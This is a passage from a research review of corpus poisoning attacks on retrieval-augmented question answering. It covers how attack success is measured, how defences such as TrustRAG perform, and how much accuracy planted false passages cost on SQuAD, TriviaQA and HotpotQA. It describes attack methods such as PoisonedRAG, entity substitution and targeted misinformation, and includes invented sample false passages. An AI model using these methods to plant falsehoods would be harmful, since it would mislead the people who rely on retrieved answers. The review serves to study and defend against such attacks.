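If the attacker's answer is the one in the passage, the invented system scores 45% on faithfulness and 35% on truth from the same 100 responses. A result reported as "accuracy on counterfactual SQuAD" is therefore ambiguous unless the study states which answer it counted as correct. Training that improves one score can also lower the other, and Ju and colleagues intend their examples for training models to rely on the passage more than on their own memory.

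### Recognising the attacker's answer

In most studies, software searches each response for the attacker's answer as an exact string and counts the attack as successful if it finds a match. Zou and colleagues scored PoisonedRAG this way and found only small differences from human judgement. In one mismatch, the response named John Williams, the attacker's answer, but said he was the answer in an alternate universe. The software counted this as a successful attack, but the human evaluators did not.

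String matching is less reliable when the attacker's target answer is short. Zhang, Chen and colleagues point out that if the target is "no", the abstention "I do not know" counts as a success because it contains those letters. String matching can also miss successes, presumably when the response words the answer differently. On MS MARCO, a benchmark of Bing search queries, the ASR of black-box PoisonedRAG was 58% by string matching, 69% by a judge model (a language model that grades responses) and 73% when people checked the same responses. For CorruptRAG, the three methods gave results within three percentage points of each other.

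Studies differ in how they count hedged responses, which mention both the correct answer and the attacker's. *PURPOSE* (2026) describes a response that a matching rule classed as a failed attack because it contained the correct date, 1850, alongside the false answer. The judge in that study labels such responses "both" and counts them towards ASR. Zhou and colleagues instead exclude any response that matches both answers. In *Addressing Corpus Knowledge Poisoning Attacks on RAG Using Sparse Attention* (2026), a response is correct if it contains the right answer and a successful attack if it contains the attacker's. A hedged response can therefore count towards both accuracy and ASR, so the two rates can add up to more than 100%.

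Zhou and colleagues compared their matching software with human labels on 450 responses, 150 from each of the software's three categories. The two disagreed on 26. Alternative names and formatting caused 12 of the disagreements, and hedging caused 7.

Judge models can do well at deciding whether an attack worked. The judge in *ToxicRAG* received the system's answers from before and after the attack, and its verdict matched the majority of three human annotators on 96 of 100 NQ questions and 93 of 100 HotpotQA questions.

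### What ASR can hide about a defence

Dahal and Xiong examined how a defence affects these measures. They used PoisonedRAG passages for 100 questions from each of HotpotQA and NQ, with a retriever that returned five passages and Llama 3 8B as the main reader. For every question, they saved the answers from clean and poisoned retrieval, each with and without the defence. They kept the question, the attacker's answer, the reader and its settings the same across these four conditions.

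The table shows how many HotpotQA responses contained the attacker's answer as a string when each question had one poisoned passage. The defence, TrustRAG, filters suspicious passages and then has the model resolve conflicts between the retrieved text and its parametric knowledge.

| Retrieval | No defence | TrustRAG |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 17 | 29 |
| Poisoned | 60 | 60 |

With poisoned retrieval, TrustRAG seems to have done nothing, but the total of 60 covers different questions in the two columns. On 20 questions the string disappeared when the defence was on, which Dahal and Xiong call prevented failures. On 20 others it appeared only when the defence was on, and these are introduced failures. They define

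net reduction = prevented − introduced

which is 20 − 20 = 0 here. A report that counted only prevented failures would credit TrustRAG with stopping a third of the attacks. With five poisoned passages per question the defence did much better. It prevented 65 failures and introduced one, and the total fell from 96 to 32.

TrustRAG raised the number of matches by 12 with clean passages. This narrowed the gap between clean and poisoned retrieval from 43 to 31, so TrustRAG appears to help in evaluations that measure how much an attack adds to the clean rate. The whole improvement comes from worse results with clean passages. Dahal and Xiong therefore report the net reduction and the clean change separately.

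### Mentioning an answer and endorsing it

Dahal and Xiong then had a judge model, GPT-4o-mini, read the same responses and decide whether each one endorsed the attacker's answer. It could also reply that it was uncertain. Besides TrustRAG they tested KeywordAgg, which answers from each passage separately and combines the keywords, and a prompt telling the reader to be careful with unreliable evidence. These are the results out of 100 questions with one poisoned passage each:

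| Benchmark and defence | Contains the string | Judged to endorse it | Judge uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, none | 60 | 35 | 9 |
| HotpotQA, KeywordAgg | 60 | 34 | 13 |
| HotpotQA, warning prompt | 72 | 61 | 10 |
| HotpotQA, TrustRAG | 60 | 11 | 10 |
| NQ, none | 64 | 42 | 11 |
| NQ, KeywordAgg | 42 | 20 | 13 |
| NQ, warning prompt | 70 | 55 | 13 |
| NQ, TrustRAG | 46 | 7 | 11 |

Without a defence, 60 HotpotQA responses contained the attacker's answer, but the judge found only 35 that endorsed it. Counting all nine uncertain responses as endorsements would raise the total to 44. The choice of measure also changes the ranking of defences. On NQ, KeywordAgg beats TrustRAG by string matching, but TrustRAG is clearly better by endorsement. The warning prompt did worse than no defence on both measures.

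TrustRAG benefits most from the change of measure because its responses often discuss the false claim in order to reject it. Dahal and Xiong read all 40 pairs of HotpotQA responses in which TrustRAG had changed the string-match result. String matching had counted 20 as failures prevented and 20 as failures introduced, but their reading confirmed 16 of the prevented failures and only 6 of the introduced ones. In the other 14 cases counted as introduced failures, the response mentioned the attacker's answer while questioning or rejecting the evidence for it.

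Another scoring problem came from an early version of the code, which saved only the first line of each KeywordAgg response. This error reduced the number of HotpotQA matches from 60 to 23 with one poisoned passage and from 91 to 26 with five.

### How far to trust the judge

To check the judge, Dahal and Xiong labelled 100 responses without seeing which model, defence or condition had produced them. Five had no defined attacker's answer. Of the other 95, the judge's verdict was uncertain for 26 and matched the human label for 64 of the remaining 69. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and equals 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.74. The judge was less reliable on whether a response was correct. Its verdict was uncertain for 30 of 98 responses and matched the human label for 50 of the other 68, for a kappa of 0.40.

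Agreement is weaker here than in ToxicRAG, but the samples differ because Dahal and Xiong deliberately included many difficult cases, such as responses whose labels had changed or about which the judge had been uncertain. The audit supports using the judge to compare endorsement, as long as the uncertain cases are reported beside the totals. It gives much less support for using the judge to measure accuracy.

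Dahal and Xiong's study does not establish how much accuracy, if any, TrustRAG loses when the passages are clean. They ran it with clean passages on 200 further questions from each benchmark, but the judge could not decide whether the response was correct for 147 of the HotpotQA questions and 139 of the NQ questions. Exact match could not measure accuracy either, because TrustRAG's typical response was about 170 words long. A defence can lower endorsement by making responses vague, and these results don't rule that out. The study also tested adapted versions of the published defences, so it does not establish how the originals would rank.

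### The attacker's answer without an attack

ASR has a general problem: it can count a match even when no passage has been corrupted. With clean retrieval and no defence, the attacker's answer still appeared 17 times on HotpotQA and twice on NQ. The paper doesn't explain the difference, but some HotpotQA questions name two things and ask which one fits, so a response can easily mention the wrong one.

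Dahal and Xiong's matched responses let them separate these cases from the effects of the attack. Of the 60 HotpotQA matches with one poisoned passage, 46 were new and 14 had also appeared with clean retrieval. When they removed the poisoned passage and ran the reader again, the string disappeared in 45 of the 46 new matches. On NQ, 62 of the 64 matches were new, and 60 of those disappeared. Almost a quarter of the apparent successes on HotpotQA therefore existed before the attack, compared with 3% on NQ. An ASR without a clean baseline would exaggerate the difference between the two benchmarks. Dahal and Xiong also tested passages designed to mislead only in combination with true ones.

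Filtering the questions before the attack can deal with the same problem. In *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Zhang, Xin and colleagues (2025) sampled 500 questions and had GPT-4o-mini invent a false answer to each. They removed the questions that the clean system already answered with the invented answer, then drew 100 from the rest. This filter keeps questions that the system gets wrong in other ways, so clean accuracy can be below 100%. On the selected questions, it was 82% for NQ, 92% for HotpotQA and 93% for SQuAD.

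## Why does a model accept a false passage?

A language model generates its answer one token at a time. At each step, it assigns every possible next token a probability based on what it learned in training (its parametric knowledge) and the text in the prompt. A false passage can change the answer by shifting these probabilities. Suppose a model is asked for the capital of Poland. With no passages, it might give "Warsaw" nine times the probability of "Kraków". With a passage that calls Kraków the capital, it might give "Kraków" twice the probability of "Warsaw". Researchers call this clash between parametric knowledge and the prompt a knowledge conflict.

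Training a reader to use its passages also makes it more likely to follow a false one. Longpre and colleagues showed the effect with T5, a Google language model that they fine-tuned on NQ. They measured how often it repeated its original answer when the passage gave a substitute:

memorisation ratio = original answers / (original answers + substitute answers)

The more often the training passages contained the right answer, the lower this ratio was after training. Adding altered passages to T5's training data, with the substitute answer marked as correct, cut the ratio from 27.1% to 1.9% on test questions whose answers also occurred in the training set. It also raised accuracy from 32.9% to 40.0% on unaltered questions whose answers did not occur there. T5 thus became better at reading true passages, but it almost never gave a memorised right answer when the passage was false.

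Some decoding methods, which adjust the probabilities as the model writes, push further in this direction. *Enhancing Contextual Understanding in Large Language Models through Contrastive Decoding* (2024) proposes one and scores it on faithfulness to altered passages. Jiang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From Context-Aware to Conflict-Aware*, show what this costs when the passage is wrong. Written as odds in favour of the right answer, the adjustment is

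adjusted odds = (odds without the passage)^(1−τ) × (odds with the passage)^τ

Ordinary generation corresponds to τ = 1, and most of these methods set τ higher. In the Polish example, the odds of "Warsaw" over "Kraków" are 9 without the passage and 1/2 with it. Setting τ to 1.5 lowers the odds with the passage to about 0.12, which makes "Kraków" more than eight times as likely as "Warsaw" instead of twice as likely.

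### Why two well-known studies disagree

Longpre and colleagues concluded that reader models rely too much on memory. They tested only questions that the reader had answered correctly from the unaltered passage. When they replaced the answer in the passage, readers trained on NQ still gave the original answer up to 20% of the time, and readers trained on NewsQA, a benchmark about news articles, up to 75%. Many of the other responses matched neither the original answer nor the replacement. For example, when a passage stated that "El Pollo Loco" means "Chile" instead of "the crazy chicken", the reader answered "the oiled bird".

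Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth*, found nearly the opposite. They asked eight models, including ChatGPT and GPT-4, to answer questions from memory and write a text supporting each answer. They dropped questions on which a model changed its answer after seeing its own text. For the rest, they chose a different answer and had ChatGPT write a passage from scratch to support it. On PopQA, a benchmark of questions about famous and obscure entities, the memorisation ratio fell to 3.7% for ChatGPT and 8.9% for GPT-4 when the models were given only two such passages.

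The form of the false text explains part of the difference. When Xie and colleagues swapped names instead, the models often kept their original answers. One altered text described London as the capital of the USA and the home of the Washington Monument, and ChatGPT still answered "Washington D.C." *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (2026) treats this earlier resistance as an artefact of crude substitutions. That is probably too strong, since swapped answers did more damage than other kinds of bad passage in the *Magic Mushroom* experiments.

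Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026), in *Memory vs. Context?*, tested how the form of a false text affects the answers of 31 models. Replacing a one-line false statement with a fluent passage of about 120 tokens made the false answer more probable in every model, by a median of 19 percentage points. Coherence may not be the whole reason, because in one model with 2.8 billion parameters, inserting an unrelated paragraph about plant cells between the false statement and the question raised the share of false answers from 29% to 93%. In newer model families, the same kind of filler often lowered that share.

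The models also differed. Longpre and colleagues had fine-tuned their readers on questions like those in the test, which caused much of the memorisation. On test questions whose answers did not occur in the training set, the memorisation ratio was only 1.5%, even before they added altered passages to the training data. Xie and colleagues used general-purpose models, told them to answer from the evidence, and offered a choice between the two answers and "uncertain". They also kept questions that a model had answered wrongly from memory, so following the passage was sometimes correct. For example, one model had named the wrong producer for the film *The Cardinal*, and the contrary passage gave the right one, Otto Preminger.

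### How many passages are false

The models in Xie and colleagues' experiment were much less likely to give way when some of the evidence supported their original answer. These are the memorisation ratios on PopQA:

| Supporting passages | Contrary passages | ChatGPT | GPT-4 | Llama 2 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 3.7% | 8.9% | 3.0% |
| 1 | 2 | 30.0% | 50.3% | 21.6% |
| 1 | 1 | 43.0% | 65.4% | 58.4% |
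| 2 | 2 | 63.3% | 75.4% | 62.9% |
| 2 | 1 | 86.2% | 91.0% | 72.9% |
| 2 | 0 | 99.8% | 99.8% | 96.0% |

All three models tended to give the answer that most of the passages supported, but GPT-4 kept its original answer about half the time even when passages contradicting it outnumbered those supporting it two to one. Xie and colleagues call this confirmation bias. The effect may be smaller in practice, because the model wrote much of the supporting text, and a retrieved passage may support the answer less directly.

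Park and Lee (2024), in *Toward Robust RALMs*, used real retrieved passages. They took NQ questions that each of eight models answered correctly from five passages, then inserted one passage with a false answer. Most of the right answers stayed the same, but 12% to 33% changed to the false one, and another 5% to 11% changed to something else.

Repeating a claim can sway a model almost as much as having a real majority of sources support it. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) gave 13 open models conflicting tables about fictional people and places, so the models could not use parametric knowledge to choose between them. The models generally preferred claims attributed to a government agency over those attributed to social media users. Showing the social media table twice reversed that preference. The shift was about 34 points when the two copies named different users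 and 30 when they named the same user. When a single table listed both users as its sources, the shift was only 6 points. Most of the effect therefore came from the repeated text, which an attacker can supply without any independent sources.

The order of the passages also matters, but the direction of the effect varies. In Xie and colleagues' tests with one passage on each side, Llama 2 7B had a memorisation ratio of 33.3% when the supporting passage came first and 82.8% when it came second, so it favoured whichever passage came last. ChatGPT slightly favoured the first, and GPT-4 was almost unaffected. *Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found a consistent bias towards earlier evidence in seven models. An experiment that always puts the false passage in the same position may therefore overstate the damage for one model and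 understate it for another.

### What the model knows and how plausible the falsehood is

Models tend to hold on to facts about well-known things, which they have presumably met more often in training. When GPT-4 was given one passage supporting its remembered answer and one contradicting it, its memorisation ratio reached about 80% on the most popular PopQA questions. Fouilhé and colleagues found this pattern for capital cities in only 17 of their 31 models, and it was absent from the largest, Qwen3-32B. They suggest that models trained on far more text may store even rare facts so firmly that popularity no longer matters. Longpre and colleagues found that reader models accepted a false answer more readily when it named a popular person rather than an obscure one, at least on questions close to their training data.

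A model can be harder to persuade when it is uncertain. *DynamicQA* (Marjanović, Yu and colleagues, 2024) studied facts on which a model's parameters hold conflicting information. According to *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context*, it found these facts harder to update through a passage.

Models are less likely to accept absurd answers. When Longpre and colleagues replaced a date or number with a name, the reader model kept its original answer at least 83% of the time on questions similar to its training data. Luo, Rath and colleagues (2026), in *Choosing a Side is not Enough*, found a similar pattern in five recent models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5. They wrote false documents for 86 questions in psychology, economics and health that every model answered correctly at least 80% of the time without help. In a multiple-choice test, the models adopted the document's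 false answer in most cases. The models were most resistant on FaithEval, a benchmark whose passages contradict common sense.

Luo and colleagues also embedded the documents in realistic tasks, such as drafting a leaflet. The models flagged the least plausible claims almost every time, but the most plausible ones only about a quarter of the time. The models themselves scored the claims for plausibility, so the scores may not match what an expert would find convincing. Still, the result suggests that benchmarks built on obvious falsehoods will make models look safer than they are.

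### What the prompt tells the model

Telling a model to be careful does not reliably help. Schuster and colleagues instructed models to assess the credibility of the sources and ignore simple repetition. This weakened the effect of repetition, but in most cases it did not restore the original preference for the government source. Park and Lee asked models to report any conflict between passages. On NQ questions with a planted conflict, detection rates ranged from under 1% to 36%, with GPT-4o-mini at 12%. The warning prompt that Dahal and Xiong tested made results worse.

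Small changes in a prompt's wording can greatly affect whether a model accepts a false passage, even when they have no bearing on the passage's reliability. Fouilhé and colleagues kept the false statement the same and changed only how the prompt asked for the capital. The rate at which Qwen3-14B gave the memorised answer differed by 95 percentage points between a plain question and a sentence beginning "Of course, the capital of". Testing a single prompt therefore cannot establish how much a model relies on its passages in general.

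### Lost answers without a false passage

Yigit-Sert varied the number of false passages while tracking only answers that the model already knew. Without passages, GPT-4o answered 74 of the 100 TruthfulQA questions correctly and Llama 3.1 8B answered 49. Each model then received three passages per question, in shuffled order, with an instruction to choose the most reliable information if they conflicted. The published rates correspond to these numbers of lost answers:

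| False passages out of three | GPT-4o (of 74) | Llama 3.1 8B (of 48) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 28 (38%) | 20 (42%) |
| 1 | 31 (42%) | 23 (48%) |
| 2 | 34 (46%) | 28 (58%) |
| 3 | 42 (57%) | 27 (56%) |

Llama's rates are consistent with a total of 48 questions rather than the stated 49. GPT-4o lost 14 more known answers with three false passages than with three clean ones.

GPT-4o probably lost 28 answers with clean passages more because of how the passages were prepared and the responses scored than because of any misleading content. Yigit-Sert searched Wikipedia for the question together with its correct answer, took the three best-matching paragraphs and cut each to its first three or four sentences. No one checked that the shortened paragraphs still contained the answer. Responses were graded by hand and marked wrong if they did not express the correct fact, so a response saying that the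 passages did not settle the question would count as a lost answer.

The confidence scores support this interpretation. Yigit-Sert graded each response 0 if it hedged, 1 if it was neutral and 2 if it was assertive. GPT-4o's wrong answers scored 1.6 points higher on average with three false passages than with three clean ones. Since the maximum score is 2, the wrong answers with clean passages must have averaged below 0.4, which means at least 17 of the 28 were hedged. Clean passages seem mostly to have made GPT-4o hedge, while false ones made it confidently wrong. For example, a model given false passages stated without qualification that the human brain has 97 billion neurons, although the well-established figure is about 86 billion.

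The sample is too small for fine comparisons. Each of GPT-4o's rates has a margin of error of about 11 percentage points, and its results with zero and one false passage differ by only three questions, as do its results with one and two. However, a statistical test over all 100 questions found that accuracy differed between the four conditions by more than chance would explain. Llama 3.1 8B wrote all the false passages, so its own results show how it responds to text in its own style.

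### Inside the model

Some models detect a conflict but still follow the false passage. In Luo and colleagues' multiple-choice test, Gemini 3.5 Flash and two open models flagged the conflict more often in their reasoning, which users often do not see, than in the explanations they gave with their answers. Yang and colleagues found signs of such conflicts in models' internal activations, even though the models resolved them poorly.

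Fouilhé and colleagues looked for the layer at which either the false answer or the memorised one becomes clearly more probable. They used the logit lens, which converts each layer's output into probabilities for the next token. In every model family, the probabilities of the two answers separated clearly only in the second half of the layers. This shows where the preference becomes readable, but not what causes it.

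Other researchers have tried to trace the choice to particular attention heads, the components that pass information between positions in the text. Some heads seemed to promote the memorised answer and others the one in the prompt. However, Fouilhé and colleagues cite work by Li and colleagues (2025) in which heads switched roles when the degree of conflict changed slightly. Adjusting a single head may therefore not reliably make a model resist false passages.

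## How much accuracy is lost on single-fact questions in TriviaQA and SQuAD?

An attacker can make the passage behind a single-fact question false by changing one name or date. But a well-known fact may appear in dozens of passages, and altering one leaves the rest intact. This repetition should protect TriviaQA more than SQuAD, whose questions each come from one particular paragraph.

### One misleading sentence in a SQuAD paragraph

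The earliest of these experiments involved no search. Jia and Liang (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, gave SQuAD models the right paragraph with one distracting sentence added at the end. Their software built this sentence by changing the question's key words and turning the new question into a statement with a made-up answer. For example, "What ABC division handles domestic television distribution?" became "The NBC division of Central Park handles foreign television distribution." Crowdworkers corrected the grammar and removed any sentence that contradicted the right answer, which the paragraph still contained.

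Across 16 published models, average F1 fell from 75.4% to 36.4%. This was close to a worst case, because Jia and Liang tried up to five versions of the added sentence for each question and counted the one that hurt the model most. With a randomly chosen version, the average for the same models works out to 46.6%. Human F1 fell only from 92.6% to 89.2% with the random version.

The models seem to have been matching words. *Did the Model Understand the Question?* (2018) examined 100 of these examples with a later SQuAD model and measured how much each word of the question contributed to the answer. The extra sentence misled the model when it changed a word to which the model gave little weight, and failed when it lacked a word on which the model relied. A model that gave little weight to "domestic", for example, could take its answer from a sentence about foreign distribution. Jia and Liang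 also tried strings of ten meaningless words, chosen by querying the model repeatedly, and these cut the average F1 of four models from 75.7% to 6.7%. Models that fragile are no longer in use, and the test did not measure whether a retriever would have found the misleading sentence.

### False documents in SQuAD's collection

In *Attacking Open-domain Question Answering by Injecting Misinformation*, Pan, Kan and colleagues (2021) added the search step and used text that was actually false. They put false versions of the roughly 2,000 paragraphs behind SQuAD's development questions into a collection of one million Wikipedia passages that also contained the originals. BM25 retrieved five passages for each question, and five reader models trained on SQuAD, including RoBERTa and DeBERTa, each selected an answer from them.

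Crowdworkers wrote some of the false versions and had to change key facts throughout the paragraph while keeping it fluent and realistic. One edit changed a statement that Nikola Tesla worked every day to say that he worked "every day but Sunday". A language model produced the rest by repeatedly blanking out a phrase and filling the gap with something different, so that later changes could fit earlier ones. For example, after moving a stadium from Santa Clara to Atlanta, it could also change California to Georgia. The crowdworkers and the model worked without the questions, except in a targeted attack, where the model replaced the exact words that answered each question.

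These are the averages over the five readers:

| False passages planted | Number | Exact match |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 56.7% |
| Written by people | 2,023 | 52.3% |
| Machine-written, phrases replaced | 19,796 | 47.4% |
| Machine-written, names, dates and numbers replaced | 18,233 | 44.7% |
| All of the above together | 40,052 | 44.4% |
| Machine-written, targeted at the questions | 10,101 | 26.5% |

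The attacker's knowledge of the questions mattered far more than the number of false passages. The targeted attack used a quarter as many false passages as the largest untargeted attack, but it caused more than twice the accuracy loss and eliminated over half of the correct answers.

The human-written text looks weak in the table, but the comparison is uneven because people wrote one false version of each paragraph and the model wrote nine or ten. Pan and colleagues therefore also gave readers the true paragraph together with one false version of each of the three untargeted kinds, two of which were machine-written. Most of the wrong answers came from machine-written text, but chance alone would produce that majority. At most, this test supports the conclusion that people had no clear advantage.

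A planted passage can do harm by pushing the true one out of the results or by putting a wrong answer next to it. The figures for DeBERTa, the strongest reader, allow a rough separation of the two effects:

| Collection | True paragraph in the top five | Exact match |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 76.0% | 62.3% |
| All untargeted false passages | 45.6% | 48.1% |
| Targeted false passages | 45.7% | 29.5% |

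Both attacks displaced the true paragraph about equally often, so the gap of nearly 19 points between them must come mostly from the wrong answers in the targeted passages.

A better retriever did not improve DeBERTa's accuracy under the targeted attack. Replacing BM25 with ColBERT, a neural retriever that Pan and colleagues trained further on SQuAD, raised DeBERTa's clean exact match to 67.5%, but its score under the attack was 28.9%, slightly lower than with BM25.

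Crowdworkers also answered 500 of the questions using the true paragraph and three untargeted false versions of it. Their exact match was 69%, compared with 87% when the other three passages were unrelated. DeBERTa fell from 87% to 75% on the same test. Nothing marked the true paragraph as true, so even a careful person could only judge which version sounded most plausible.

All five of these readers copy their answers from the passages, as most systems did before RAG with large language models took over.

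### Poisoned Wikipedia articles on TriviaQA

*Defending Against Disinformation Attacks in Open-Domain Question Answering* (Weller, Khan and colleagues, 2022) gives the most detailed account of how the loss of accuracy grows on TriviaQA. It tests a defence that searches for further passages supporting the same answer, and measures an undefended system for comparison.

Weller and colleagues used two readers that take in 100 retrieved passages at a time. FiD (Fusion-in-Decoder) processes each passage separately alongside the question and combines the results as it writes the answer. ATLAS works similarly but has a retriever trained together with the reader. For each question, they poisoned between 1 and 100 of the Wikipedia articles that the passages came from, using the entity substitution method of Longpre and colleagues to replace the right answer wherever it occurred in an article. An attacker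 who edits a page would do much the same, and one poisoned article can corrupt several retrieved passages.

The evaluation includes only questions that the reader model had answered correctly from clean passages, so exact match starts at 100%. The NQ column is for comparison.

| Poisoned articles | FiD, TriviaQA | ATLAS, TriviaQA | FiD, NQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 87.0% | 91.6% | 50.1% |
| 2 | 79.4% | 81.6% | 33.0% |
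| 3 | 72.3% | 75.3% | 25.7% |
| 5 | 61.7% | 66.9% | 17.5% |
| 10 | 49.4% | 53.6% | 9.3% |
| 20 | 31.6% | 43.9% | 4.8% |
| 40 | 20.2% | 32.6% | 3.0% |
| 100 | 13.8% | 29.3% | 2.6% |

On TriviaQA, FiD lost 13% of its correct answers when one article was poisoned and about half when ten were. On NQ, it lost half with only one poisoned article. Weller and colleagues found that many more of the passages retrieved for TriviaQA originally contained the answer, so unaltered copies of it remained for longer as more articles were poisoned. Accuracy levels off after about 40 articles because by then the poisoning usually covers all 100 passages.

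Small differences in the table mean little, because Weller and colleagues got results up to three points apart when they reran the undefended FiD test on TriviaQA while trying another version of their defence. Accuracy fell more slowly when they altered randomly chosen passages instead of whole articles. The accuracy curve covers only the questions on which entity substitution works.

### One extra passage among five

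In Weller and colleagues' experiment, every false statement replaced a true one. Park and Lee kept the top five passages unchanged and added a sixth, so any true evidence remained in the prompt. Besides the false passages described earlier, they tried distractors written by a language model. For example, for a question about the first Nobel Prize in Physics, the distractor was about the first Fields Medal, a prize in mathematics. As a control, they added a random passage retrieved for another question.

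The table shows the share of correct answers on TriviaQA that each reader lost after the insertion. The first two columns cover questions whose answer appeared in at least one of the original five passages.

| Reader | Random passage | Distractor | False passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | 4.8% | 13.5% | 36.9% |
| Qwen1.5 7B | 2.8% | 9.4% | 31.2% |
| Orca 2 7B | 2.6% | 6.9% | 23.5% |
| Mistral 7B | 1.3% | 4.6% | 20.3% |
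| GPT-4o-mini | 2.0% | 6.5% | 17.9% |
| Llama 2 70B | 1.8% | 4.5% | 17.8% |
| Qwen1.5 72B | 1.2% | 3.6% | 9.5% |

A false passage reduced accuracy roughly three to four times as much as a distractor did for every reader. The ratio is approximate because the prompt in the first two columns also allowed the reader to reply "unanswerable". Most of the right answers lost to a false passage were replaced by the false answer, but between 2% and 8% of all the right answers changed to something else. When Park and Lee prompted the readers to point out contradictions between passages, GPT-4o-mini flagged 8% of the planted ones on TriviaQA, and no reader flagged more than a third.

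Distractors did much more harm when none of the top five retrieved passages contained the answer, as happened for 24% of TriviaQA questions. Park and Lee took the questions of this kind that a reader had correctly classified as unanswerable and inserted one distractor. GPT-4o-mini then answered 18% of the questions it had correctly refused, and Orca 2 answered 55%. A random passage also had some effect, but a smaller one in every reader.

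Unaltered Wikipedia text can cause the same kind of error. One TriviaQA question asks what a "Scotch Bonnet" is, and the expected answer is a chili pepper. The search returned accurate passages about both the pepper and a sea snail of the same name, and the reader answered "sea snail".

### One to three poisoned passages in a newer system

The most recent undefended results for TriviaQA come from *Addressing Corpus Knowledge Poisoning Attacks on RAG Using Sparse Attention*, which uses an ordinary RAG system as the baseline for a defence that changes how the reader processes passages. GPT-4o wrote the poisoned passages by the PoisonedRAG method for 1,000 randomly chosen questions. The experimenters then placed them among the retrieved passages themselves, so that every attack reached the reader. With Llama 8B as the reader and E5, a dense retriever, the results were:

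| Passages in the prompt | Poisoned | Contains the right answer | Contains the attacker's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 54% | 47% |
| 5 | 2 | 43% | 62% |
| 10 | 1 | 57% | 41% |
| 10 | 2 | 47% | 55% |
| 10 | 3 | 37% | 66% |

There is no TriviaQA accuracy figure for unpoisoned passages, so it is unknown how much the first poisoned passage lowers accuracy. The second and third each lower it by 10 or 11 points.

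The number of poisoned passages seems to matter more than their share of the prompt. Accuracy was seven points lower with two poisoned passages in ten than with one in five, though both are 20%. The placement of the passages should have reduced this gap, because a single poisoned passage always went next to the question, where tests on NQ found such passages generally more effective, while pairs went in random positions. With one poisoned passage, increasing the total from five to ten raised accuracy by only three points.

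With one poisoned passage in five, accuracy was 54% with the E5 retriever but 34% with Contriever, a weaker one. The attacker's answer appeared in 64% of responses with Contriever. The reader and attack method were the same in both cases, so the most likely reason for the gap is that Contriever's clean passages contained less evidence for the correct answer.

Putting the poisoned passage directly into the prompt did not exaggerate the damage by much. In a separate test, the experimenters planted one poisoned passage per question in a collection of 21 million passages and relied on the retriever to find it. With five retrieved passages, accuracy was 57%, and the attacker's answer appeared in 45% of responses.

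### The first few passages and the answers that survive

The first few corrupted passages reduce accuracy the most. On TriviaQA, the first poisoned article lowered FiD's accuracy by 13 points, the second and third by between 7 and 8 points each, and the eleventh to twentieth by under 2 points each. The losses shrank partly because fewer right answers remained to be lost, but the loss per article also fell as a share of the remaining right answers, from 13% to about 4%. ATLAS showed a similar pattern, except that its second poisoned article did slightly more damage than its first.

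Passages that are not false show the same pattern. In *Detrimental Contexts in Open-Domain Question Answering*, Oh and Thorne (2023) gave FiD the passage with the answer to an NQ question, then added distractors that shared many words with the question. One distractor changed 8.3% of the right answers, two changed 12.5%, and four changed 15.9%. Ordinary search results had a similar effect. When Oh and Thorne fed FiD the top 100 passages for NQ one at a time, it gave the right answer at some point for 62.3% of the questions but ended with the right answer for only 52.5%. They also found a gap on TriviaQA. A model this sensitive to extra passages will lose some right answers when almost any passage is added, and more when the passage is false.

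Some answers stay correct under attack only because the attack fails to remove every form of the right answer from the passages. Weller and colleagues read 20 of the TriviaQA questions that FiD still answered correctly with 100 poisoned articles. In 13 of them (65%), the right answer appeared nowhere in the passages, so FiD must have used its parametric knowledge. These were generally obvious questions, such as which country Dubrovnik is in. In the other seven (35%), the substitution had missed another form of the answer. For example, one question asked for a dance craze named after a city in South Carolina. The answer list had "The Charleston" and "Charleston dance" but not plain "Charleston", so that word stayed in the text and FiD copied it.

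If those 20 cases are typical, about 9 of the 13.8 points that FiD kept came from memory and about 5 from incomplete poisoning, but the sample is so small that the margin of error is wide. Nobody has done the same check for ATLAS, which kept 29.3%.

Incomplete corruption probably raises accuracy on SQuAD too. Pan and colleagues' reader models could only copy answers from the passages they were given. With all the untargeted false passages in the collection, DeBERTa answered 48.1% of the questions correctly, although it received the true paragraph for only 45.6%. So at least some of its right answers came from other passages, most likely false versions whose edits had not changed the answer.

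Newer systems may give both the right answer and the attacker's in the same response. In the sparse-attention experiments, this happened with Qwen3-8B, a model that reasons at length before it answers. With one poisoned passage in five, 80% of its TriviaQA responses contained the right answer and 81% contained the attacker's, so at least 61% contained both.

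## Are the multi-hop questions of HotpotQA easier to corrupt?

Most questions in TriviaQA and SQuAD depend on one fact, and most questions in HotpotQA depend on two. This could make HotpotQA either easier or harder to corrupt. Two facts give an attacker two chances to spoil the answer. If a false passage about one fact misleads the reader with probability p, and false passages about both facts work independently, the reader goes wrong with probability

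1 − (1 − p)²

which is 51% when p is 30%. On the other hand, an attacker usually wants one particular wrong answer. A false passage about one fact produces that answer only if the reader combines it with the right information about the other.

Jiang and Bansal (2019), in *Avoiding Reasoning Shortcuts*, discuss a HotpotQA question about the singer Sachin Warrier, which asks for the city where his former employer has its headquarters. One paragraph says that Warrier was a software engineer at Tata Consultancy Services, and another says that the company is based in Mumbai. An attacker could target either fact or the whole question, as in these invented passages:

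| Target | Invented false passage | Resulting answer | What else the reader needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warrier's employer | "Before his music career, Sachin Warrier was a software engineer at Infosys." | Bengaluru | The location of Infosys's headquarters |
| The employer's headquarters | "Tata Consultancy Services has its headquarters in Delhi." | Delhi | The true passage about Warrier's job |
| The whole question | "The company that employed Sachin Warrier as a software engineer has its headquarters in Delhi." | Delhi | Nothing |

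PoisonedRAG plants passages that give a false answer to the whole question, so a model can reach that answer without combining facts from several passages. These planted passages also have an advantage over the true evidence, because no single true passage answers the full question.

### Questions with a shortcut

Some HotpotQA questions can be answered without following the chain from one paragraph to the next. Jiang and Bansal looked at 50 questions built on such a chain and found that 26 had a shortcut. One asks what title the IFFHS, a football statistics organisation, gave the footballer Kasper Schmeichel's father in a 1992 vote. Only one of the ten paragraphs mentioned such a vote, so a model could find "World's Best Goalkeeper" by matching words, without working out who the father was.

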